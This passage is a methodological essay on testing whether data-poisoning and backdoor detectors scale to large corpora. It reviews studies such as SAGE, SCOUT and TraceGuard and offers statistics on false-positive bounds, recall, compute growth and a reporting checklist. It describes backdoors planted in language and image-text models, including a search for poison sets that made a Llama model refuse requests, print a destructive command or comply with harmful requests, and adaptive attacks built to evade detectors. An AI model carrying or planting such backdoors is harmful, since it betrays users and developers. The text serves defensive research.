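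These runs used each attack's original setup. When the researchers ran all four attacks in a common setup, the backdoor never exceeded 5%, and convex polytope rose from 19% to 33% and then fell to 4% as the dataset grew. So neither the poison rate alone nor whether the dataset grows or shrinks determines how strong an attack is.

Small changes in the setup mattered at least as much as size. An attack called feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but 4% of the time on ResNet-18, a more widely used network, and 7% of the time when the researchers flipped the target image from left to right. Researchers who test a defence against such a fragile attack on a new dataset or model may credit the defence with a failure that would have happened anyway.

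### Recent detectors and the sizes they used

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still mostly test on small datasets. *SAGE*, published in October 2026, used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. Its method starts from a few images that an expert has verified, by default 20 clean and 2 poisoned. For every other image i, it computes

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)).

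The sums run over the verified images j. Here gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is the similarity between two images' features, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The score is the poisoned share of the verified images, weighted by similarity, and the method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

The time to score an image doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Scoring 50,000 images took 4 minutes on one GPU, after half an hour to train the feature extractor. At that speed, a billion images of the same small size would take about 56 days on one GPU. Verifying clean examples is harder to scale. Random clean examples caused about ten times as many false positives as examples spread evenly over the classes, so the developer needs some from every class. At the default of two per class, 200 classes would need 400 verified images. Checking them is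 slow, and according to an earlier study that the paper cites, professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

On CIFAR-10, the method caught at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every targeted attack while removing no more than 2% of the data. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 126 of 250, although the same attack with the same limit on pixel changes had given perfect recall on CIFAR-10. The Tiny ImageNet test used twice as many images, twenty times as many classes, a poison rate of 0.25% instead of 1%, and a different network, so it is unclear which change halved the recall.

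With no defence, the attack on Tiny ImageNet succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials (30%), and the screen reduced that to 2 of 20. If the screen had no effect and the trials were independent, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 12% of the time. EPIC, an older method that drops isolated items during training, removed about 40,000 of the 100,000 images and caught 87 of the 250 poisoned ones, while removing 40,000 at random would have caught about 100. With EPIC, the attack still succeeded in 30% of trials.

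On CIFAR-10, EPIC removed about 20,000 images but caught only 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. It still cut one attack's success rate from 95% to 5%. The 60 it caught may have included the few that mattered most, or the smaller training set may have weakened the attack. Either way, a developer who judged EPIC by its recall would have wrongly concluded that it didn't protect the model from this attack.

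*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on text datasets of 4,554 to 108,000 items. The defence trains a small temporary model, deletes the words of each text one at a time, and records how much each deletion lowers the model's score for the class the attacker is targeting. It treats words with an unusually high average effect as suspected triggers and removes every text in the targeted class that contains one.

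The detector's protection did not weaken steadily as the datasets grew. With MobileBERT, a compact language model, a rare-word backdoor still succeeded after screening on 7.6% of triggered inputs for a set of 6,920 film reviews, 23.6% for a set of 25,000 texts, and 2.9% for a set of 108,000 news items. The middle set had by far the longest texts, so length may matter more than the number of items. A backdoor triggered by writing style succeeded about half the time on the largest set. The poison rates were 5% to 10%, so the largest set held thousands of poisoned texts, far more than a small attacker could place.

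The screening added 19% to 32% to the training time when Afane and colleagues tested it with three compact models on two small medical datasets. The defence reruns the model for every deleted word, so its compute grows roughly with the square of a text's length. A 1,000-word web page would take about 2,800 times as much compute as a 19-word film review, the average length in the smallest of the three review and news sets. Long texts are also more likely to contain a suspected trigger by accident. If one word in a thousand were a suspected trigger, the defence would discard about 2% of 20-word texts and 63% of 1,000-word texts. Neither problem depends on the number of documents in the dataset.

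Some papers claim that a detector is scalable but barely test this. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, call their detector "highly scalable" and discuss web datasets with up to 5.85 billion image-text pairs. They turned images into vectors with a public model of 1.2 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on at most 500 images to recognise altered ones. They tested the classifiers on 176,200 images, including 26,000 from ten ImageNet classes and 140,000 faces. By scalability they partly mean that a developer can easily add detectors for new attacks, which is useful but doesn't show that the detector would work on billions of images.

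Half of the images in the main test sets were poisoned, a far higher share than any web crawl would contain. The altered images were also adversarial examples, which have small changes that fool an already trained model. The experiments measured whether a classifier could recognise these images, not whether training on them would harm a model. The large face test is still useful for estimating false positives. If a classifier flagged none of the 70,000 clean faces, its true false positive rate would very likely be below about 0.004%. On 5.85 billion similar images, that could still mean 250,000 false alarms. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also cites good results on CIFAR-100, a set of traffic signs and the small photo collection Caltech-101 as evidence of scalability. Those results are better evidence that the defence works on different kinds of picture than that it scales.

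The 15-minute outlier search for image-caption data comes closest to a clean test of dataset size. It stayed accurate against most attacks on a dataset about five times larger. The two datasets came from different web collections, but the result suggests that size alone need not make a detector fail if the signal it relies on is still present in the larger dataset.

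## How should a claim that a detector scales be tested?

The two datasets in the CLIP outlier study differed in content as well as size. A cleaner test changes one thing at a time. Most of the steps below come from published studies, but no study seems to have followed them all.

### The same data at three sizes

The tester starts with the largest corpus they can score, say 10 million documents, and draws random subsets of 1 million and 100,000 documents from it. The draws must be random because the first 100,000 pages of a crawl may come from a few websites. All three corpora then have about the same mix of sources, languages and lengths, and the tester runs the same scoring model on each. Hu and colleagues had limited compute for their extra backdoor tests at low poison rates, so they gave each model its own corpus, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest model to 100 billion for the largest.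 Those runs can't isolate the effect of corpus size because model size increased with it.

Testing whether a detector scales requires at least three dataset sizes, because a straight line fits any two points and a third is needed to show whether the trend bends. The largest dataset should be at least 100 times the size of the smallest, since a problem that grows with the data can be too small to notice over a factor of five.

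The tester then plants poisoned items in two series.

| Corpus size | Poisoned items, count fixed | Their share of the corpus | Poisoned items, rate fixed at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1 million | 300 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 300 | 0.003% | 30,000 |

The fixed-count series represents an attacker who can place only a limited number of documents. It matters most for backdoors, given the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The fixed-rate series represents an attacker who controls a source, such as an encyclopedia, that supplies a steady share of the corpus. Both series use the same smallest corpus, so the tester builds five poisoned corpora instead of six.

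Running only one series could miss a failure, because a detector's performance does not vary simply with the poison rate. One measure in the CLIP outlier study ranked poison near the top at a rate of 0.01% and at the bottom at 1%. Recall can also fall sharply when there is more poison. With the corpus size held constant, the detector in *TraceGuard* caught all the poison from one attack at a 10% rate but only 3% of it at a 20% rate.

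A real attacker also chooses how many items to insert, which is a reason to try several other counts on at least one corpus. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a dilemma for attackers of image classifiers, in which inserting more items makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. A test at a single count might happen to use one at which the detector is strong.

Other researchers should be able to rebuild the same corpora. Halder and colleagues derived the random seed for poisoning from the name of each data file, so anyone with the files and the code can reproduce the poison exactly. They also trained a clean model for each poisoned one, with the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule.

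### Freezing the cut-off

The tester sets the detector's cut-off on the smallest corpus and applies it unchanged to the larger ones. The tester could choose a better cut-off for each corpus by using the labels that mark the planted poison, but a developer screening real data has no such labels. Any drift in recall or the false positive rate as the corpus grows is one of the test's results.

Some drift is predictable. For example, a detector that searches the whole corpus for an item's nearest neighbours will find closer ones as the corpus grows. In data that vary in 20 independent ways, a hundredfold increase in size shortens typical distances by about 20%, so a distance cut-off set on the small corpus would flag too few items in the large one. The CLIP outlier search avoids this by comparing each image with a random batch of constant size. Cut-offs based on counts have a similar problem.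 *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), a paper on detecting poison in the documents a chatbot retrieves, lists as a limitation that its thresholds for how often an answer recurs do not adjust to the number of documents retrieved.

When a detector derives its cut-off from each corpus, the tester fixes the rule, such as "remove the top 5%", and reports how much the cut-off changes between corpora.

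A detector's cut-off may be looser than it sounds if the noise is measured over a shorter period than the price move. The detector of economic announcements that Huang and colleagues studied accepted a price move if it exceeded ten standard deviations. But the standard deviation was for one second of trading, while the move was measured over two minutes, when ordinary noise is about 11 times larger. The cut-off was therefore less than one standard deviation of two-minute noise, and pure noise passed it 36% of the time. A second detector, with a cut-off of three correctly scaled standard deviations, let through 0.27% of pure noise. In a simulation where 2% of the candidates were real events, the first detector had a precision of 5% and the second 88%.

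### What the size of a test set can prove

Suppose a detector raises no false alarm on n clean items. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of this result is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn).

The chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the true rate is at most

3/n.

A test on 50,000 clean images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, cannot support a claim of a false positive rate below 6 × 10⁻⁵, even if the detector raises no false alarms. At that rate, a billion clean items would produce 60,000 false alarms. To support a claim of one false alarm in a million, the tester needs 3 million clean items with no false alarms, or more items if there are a few.

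| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Clean items needed to support one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17 million |

Developers need rates this low if they plan to review every flagged document, but not if they are willing to discard 5% of the corpus. A few thousand clean items are enough to show that a rate is close to 5%.

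The same arithmetic applies to recall. If the true recall is 99%, the chance of catching all 300 of 300 planted items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A claim of at least 99% recall therefore needs about 300 planted items, all caught. A claim of 90% needs about 30, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000. By the recall formula, a developer who can tolerate 100 survivors needs 99.9% recall against an attacker who inserts 100,000 items. A fixed-count series of 300 is too small to show that a detector has 99.9% recall.

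Both bounds assume that the test items are independent and resemble the items the developer will screen. Three hundred variations on one template are closer to one independent test than to 300, and 3 million pages from a few websites also provide less evidence than 3 million independent pages would.

A detector's false positive rate on the same items can change when the rest of the corpus changes. *TraceGuard* removed 5% of clean pairs from the web dataset CC3M when it screened them alone. When the researchers mixed CC3M in equal parts with three other sets of clean pairs, it removed 41% of the CC3M pairs, but only 6% and 7% of the pairs from two of the others. A test on CC3M alone would have underestimated the rate for CC3M in the mixture by a factor of about eight. A tester should therefore screen the same mixture of sources that the developer will train on, and report a rate for each source.

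Recall has the same weakness, and a result for one kind of poison does not extend to others. It may not even hold for the same kind when other kinds are present. TraceGuard caught every item from the BadCLIP++ attack when that was the only attack in the corpus. When the researchers put four attacks into one corpus of 100,000 pairs, it caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ items. They then reduced BadCLIP++'s share of the poison, and overall recall rose from 70% to 86%, although the detector was no better at finding BadCLIP++. A tester should plant each kind of poison separately and then together, and report recall for each kind.

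### Recall at a stated removal budget

AUC is too coarse a measure when poison is rare. The quantity 1 − AUC is the share of clean items that rank above a poisoned item, on average. In the CLIP study by Huang and colleagues, the best result for the patch trigger was an AUC of 0.9986. At that AUC, an average of about 3,200 clean pairs would rank above a poisoned pair in a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, and about 1.4 million would in a dataset of a billion.

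The average also doesn't show how the poison is spread through the ranking. Two hypothetical detectors could each score 0.99 on a corpus with 1,000 poisoned items, with one ranking every poisoned item just below the top 1% of clean items and the other ranking 980 at the top and 20 in the middle. If the developer removes the top 0.5% of a large corpus, the first detector leaves all 1,000 poisoned items in the data and the second leaves 20. A language-model backdoor that needs more than 100 poisoned items would still work after the first screen but probably not after the second.

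The most useful figures are recall at a stated removal budget and the number of poisoned items that remain, because a developer can always choose how much data to remove. Huang and colleagues prefer AUC and put the false positive rate at 95% recall in an appendix, because a developer cannot set a cut-off that hits exactly 95% recall. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to a removal budget.

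Two budgets cover most needs: a share of the data that a developer might discard, such as 1% or 5%, and a number of items that people could read, such as 10,000. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test by retraining CLIP after removing different shares of the data. Removing 1% was enough to stop the patch trigger, and they judged 5% enough for other triggers.

### Counting all the compute

A detector's running time should include everything a developer must run to use it, including the training of any model that supplies its features, as in the CLIP outlier search. Abad and colleagues recommend comparing this time with that of ordinary training on the same hardware. They also found that some defences ran longer when there was no backdoor, so testers should also time the detector on data without poison.

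Data loading and memory can matter more than arithmetic. Just reading a billion images of 100 kilobytes each at 1 GB per second takes about 28 hours. A detector that compares 512-number vectors needs 2 GB to hold a million of them and 2 TB to hold a billion. Only the first fits on one GPU, so the developer would need a different method at the larger size, possibly with different errors. TraceGuard already switches from an exact search for neighbours to an approximate one at 30,000 items, so its accuracy results on smaller corpora are for a different algorithm.

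To estimate the running time on a corpus too large to test, the tester fits a growth exponent. If the time T grows as N^b, then two sizes give

b = log(T₂/T₁) / log(N₂/N₁).

An exponent of 1 means linear growth, and an exponent of 2 means quadratic growth. The table's baseline is a detector that takes 15 minutes on a million items.

| Growth exponent | Time for a billion items |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 250 hours |
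| 1.1 | 500 hours |
| 1.5 | 330 days |
| 2.0 | 28.5 years |

Small errors in the exponent are tolerable, but an exponent fitted to the wrong corpus sizes can be badly misleading. TraceGuard reports run times on corpora of 512 to 591,753 items. For the later stages of the method, the fitted exponents were 0.68 to 0.75, which would mean that the time per item falls as the corpus grows. But those stages took 16 to 22 minutes on about 100,000 items and 111 to 128 minutes on the largest corpus, which gives an exponent of 0.9 to 1.2. Start-up time probably dominated the smallest runs and flattened the fit. Extrapolating to a billion items gives about 18 days with an exponent of 0.72 and about 140 days with an exponent of 1.

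The opposite mistake is to overlook a quadratic step because it takes little time at the sizes tested. Suppose that 9 seconds of the 15 minutes are spent comparing every pair of items and the rest scoring items one by one. Between 10,000 and a million items, the overall exponent would round to 1.00. At a billion items, the pairwise step alone would take 2,500 hours, ten times as long as everything else. Timing each stage separately and fitting the exponent to the largest sizes can avoid both mistakes.

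### Runs without poison, and repeated runs

A developer usually does not know whether a corpus contains poison, so the tester should also run the detector on clean data to measure how much the developer loses when there is no attack. The loss can be severe for defences that change the training itself. In Abad and colleagues' tests on clean CIFAR-100, undefended models reached about 80% accuracy, while models trained with the defences CBD and Reback reached 44% and 29%.

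Web data assumed to be clean may contain accidental poison. For example, a tester who counted the repeated birthday-cake pictures in CC3M as false alarms would have penalised the CLIP outlier search for correctly flagging them. Someone should therefore check a sample of the flagged items before the tester calculates the false positive rate.

Repeated runs matter most when measuring the trained model. After one adaptive attack on TraceGuard, the backdoor worked on 12% of triggered inputs without filtering and 29% with it. The standard deviations over three training runs were 9 and 20 points, too large to tell whether filtering helped, harmed or had no effect.

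Three runs are also weak evidence, even when they all agree. If the attack fails in all three, its chance of success could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After ten failures in ten runs, the upper bound is 26%. Detection runs take much less compute to repeat than training runs, and each repeat should use newly chosen poisoned items and a new random seed.

### An attacker who tries harder

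Most tests choose the poisoned items at random. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues measured how much this understates the danger in *Pick Your Poison* (2026, unrelated to the 2023 paper of the same title). They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three backdoors, which made it refuse ordinary requests, print a destructive command or comply with harmful requests. For each backdoor, they changed only which examples from a pool of 800 or 900 were poisoned, keeping the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples the same. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

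| How the attacker chose the poisoned examples | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average result) | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Search guided by 1,500 trial runs | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

If a tester plants one random poison set and finds no backdoor after screening, the set may have been too weak to create one even without the detector. The tester can address this by trying many sets, reporting the worst case for the defender as well as the average, and stating how many trial runs the attacker had. At about three minutes per small run, 1,500 runs take around 75 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such a search costs $75 to $150, which both attackers and testers can afford.

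Their results also show that risk depends on which poisoned examples survive a screen, as well as how many. In the refusal setting, the best set of four examples worked 76% of the time, but the four that were strongest individually worked only 49% of the time together. Two screens that each miss four poisoned examples can therefore leave very different risks.

The study covers only fine-tuning with two to 12 poisoned examples, and the researchers did not test the selected sets against any active defence. Examples that work well as poison might also be easier to detect, so a tester should measure recall on the strong sets rather than assume that a detector does worse on them.

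An adaptive attacker designs the poison to evade the detector. Reports of such tests should state what the attacker knew, how much effort they spent, and how well the adapted attack worked with no defence. Without the last figure, a reader cannot tell whether the attack evaded the detector or had stopped working. In TraceGuard's tests, BadCLIP++ largely stopped working once the researchers had altered its images.

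### Retraining on the screened data

Recall and surviving poison describe the data, but the developer cares about the model, so the tester should train a model on the screened corpus and check whether the attack still works. The test needs controls that separate the effect of the detector's choices from the effect of having less data. *TraceGuard* has a good set of these controls. The table shows results for the BadCLIP++ backdoor, averaged over three training runs.

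| Items removed before training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 98% |
| As many as TraceGuard, at random | 89% | 95% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 4% | 95% |
| All the poison and nothing else | 6% | 94% |

Random removal had no effect on the attack, so the detector's choice of items made the difference. The last row, where only the poison was removed, shows the best result any screen could achieve. Accuracy fell just as much there, so the loss came from removing the poison. In a second attack, removing only the poisoned items that TraceGuard had detected cut clean accuracy from 90% to 70%. Without this control, a reader would have blamed the false positives for the loss.

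Retraining can also show that a screen makes an attack more effective. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, the backdoor worked 81% of the time with no screening, 92% after TraceGuard's screening and 94% after random removal of clean items. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that discarding clean data can make the remaining poison more effective.

### The objection of cost

Researchers could reasonably object that nobody has enough compute for all these tests. Abad and colleagues' review took more than 170 days of compute, not counting failed runs and preparation, and used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Huang and colleagues estimate that repeating the CLIP study would take about 6,700 GPU-hours.

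| Part of the CLIP study | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training poisoned models on CC3M | 1,800 |
| Running the detectors on CC3M | 288 |
| Filtering and retraining | 900 |
| Training poisoned models on the larger CC12M | 3,200 |
| Running the detectors on CC12M | 512 |

More than half of the 6,700 GPU-hours went on adding one larger dataset. A third dataset, ten times larger again, would need around 4,000 GPU-hours of training for each attack. But only 800 of the 6,700 hours (12%) went on detection. The rest went on training models, where most of the possible savings are.

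Planting poison and testing only detection uses the least compute. Graf and colleagues did this by inserting comments into stored web pages and counting how many survived the filters, without training a model. The test takes even less compute for a screen that scores each document independently, because a clean document gets the same score whatever else the corpus contains. One pass over 10 million clean documents therefore provides the clean scores for all three sizes and both series. At 0.03 seconds per document, the speed of a gradient screen such as GradSentry, this takes about 83 GPU-hours. This shortcut fails for detectors that compare documents with each other and for those, like the CLIP outlier search, that need a model trained on the poison.

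For the models that the tester does have to train, it helps that a few open models come with checkpoints saved at many points in training. If the tester starts from one of these and adds poison only during the last tenth of training, each run uses a tenth of the compute, and the same checkpoint trained further on clean data serves as the matching baseline. This shortcut is reasonable for language-model backdoors because, in the experiments on the open model Pythia, it made little difference whether the poison arrived early or late. However, the tester can't learn from it how poison from the first nine tenths of training would fare, and it works only for models with published checkpoints.

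Shared baselines would also avoid repeated work. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of results for every new paper to compare against. This works only if everyone tests on identical files. Links in CC3M keep breaking, so Huang and colleagues warn that other researchers may not reproduce their exact clean accuracy. A shared baseline therefore needs stored copies of the data, the planted items and the seeds, rather than a list of web addresses. Adaptive attacks cannot come from a shared list, because each one targets a particular detector.

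With these savings, a university group could run detection at all three sizes for every kind of poison, retrain at the smallest size for each kind, and retrain at a larger size only for the strongest attack. This leaves some combinations untested, and the published claim should be as narrow as the tests. A group that stops at 10 million items can extrapolate the running time to a billion if the exponent is steady, but it has much less reason to extrapolate recall.

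### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpora | At least three sizes, drawn at random from one source, with the largest at least 100 times the smallest |
| Poison | The kinds planted, and the number and rate of each at every size, with one series at a fixed count and one at a fixed rate |
| Cut-off | Its value or rule, and the corpus on which the tester set it |
| False positives | The number of clean items and false alarms, the 95% upper bound, and a separate rate for each source |
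| Recall | A figure for each kind of poison at stated removal budgets, with the number of items planted |
| Surviving poison | A number of items at every size, not only a percentage |
| Compute | GPU-hours and hardware, including any feature model, data loading and peak memory |
| Growth | A growth exponent for each stage, fitted to the largest sizes |
| No poison | The share of items removed, the clean accuracy and the running time on clean data |
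| Repeated runs | The number of runs and the spread of results, for detection and for training |
| Attacker | What they knew, how many poison sets they tried, their best result, and the attack success rate with no defence |
| Retraining | Attack success rate and clean accuracy after screening, after random removal of the same number of items, and after removal of all the poison |
| Files | Code, random seeds, the planted items and stored copies of the data |
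| Limits | The largest size tested, and any claim that rests on extrapolation |
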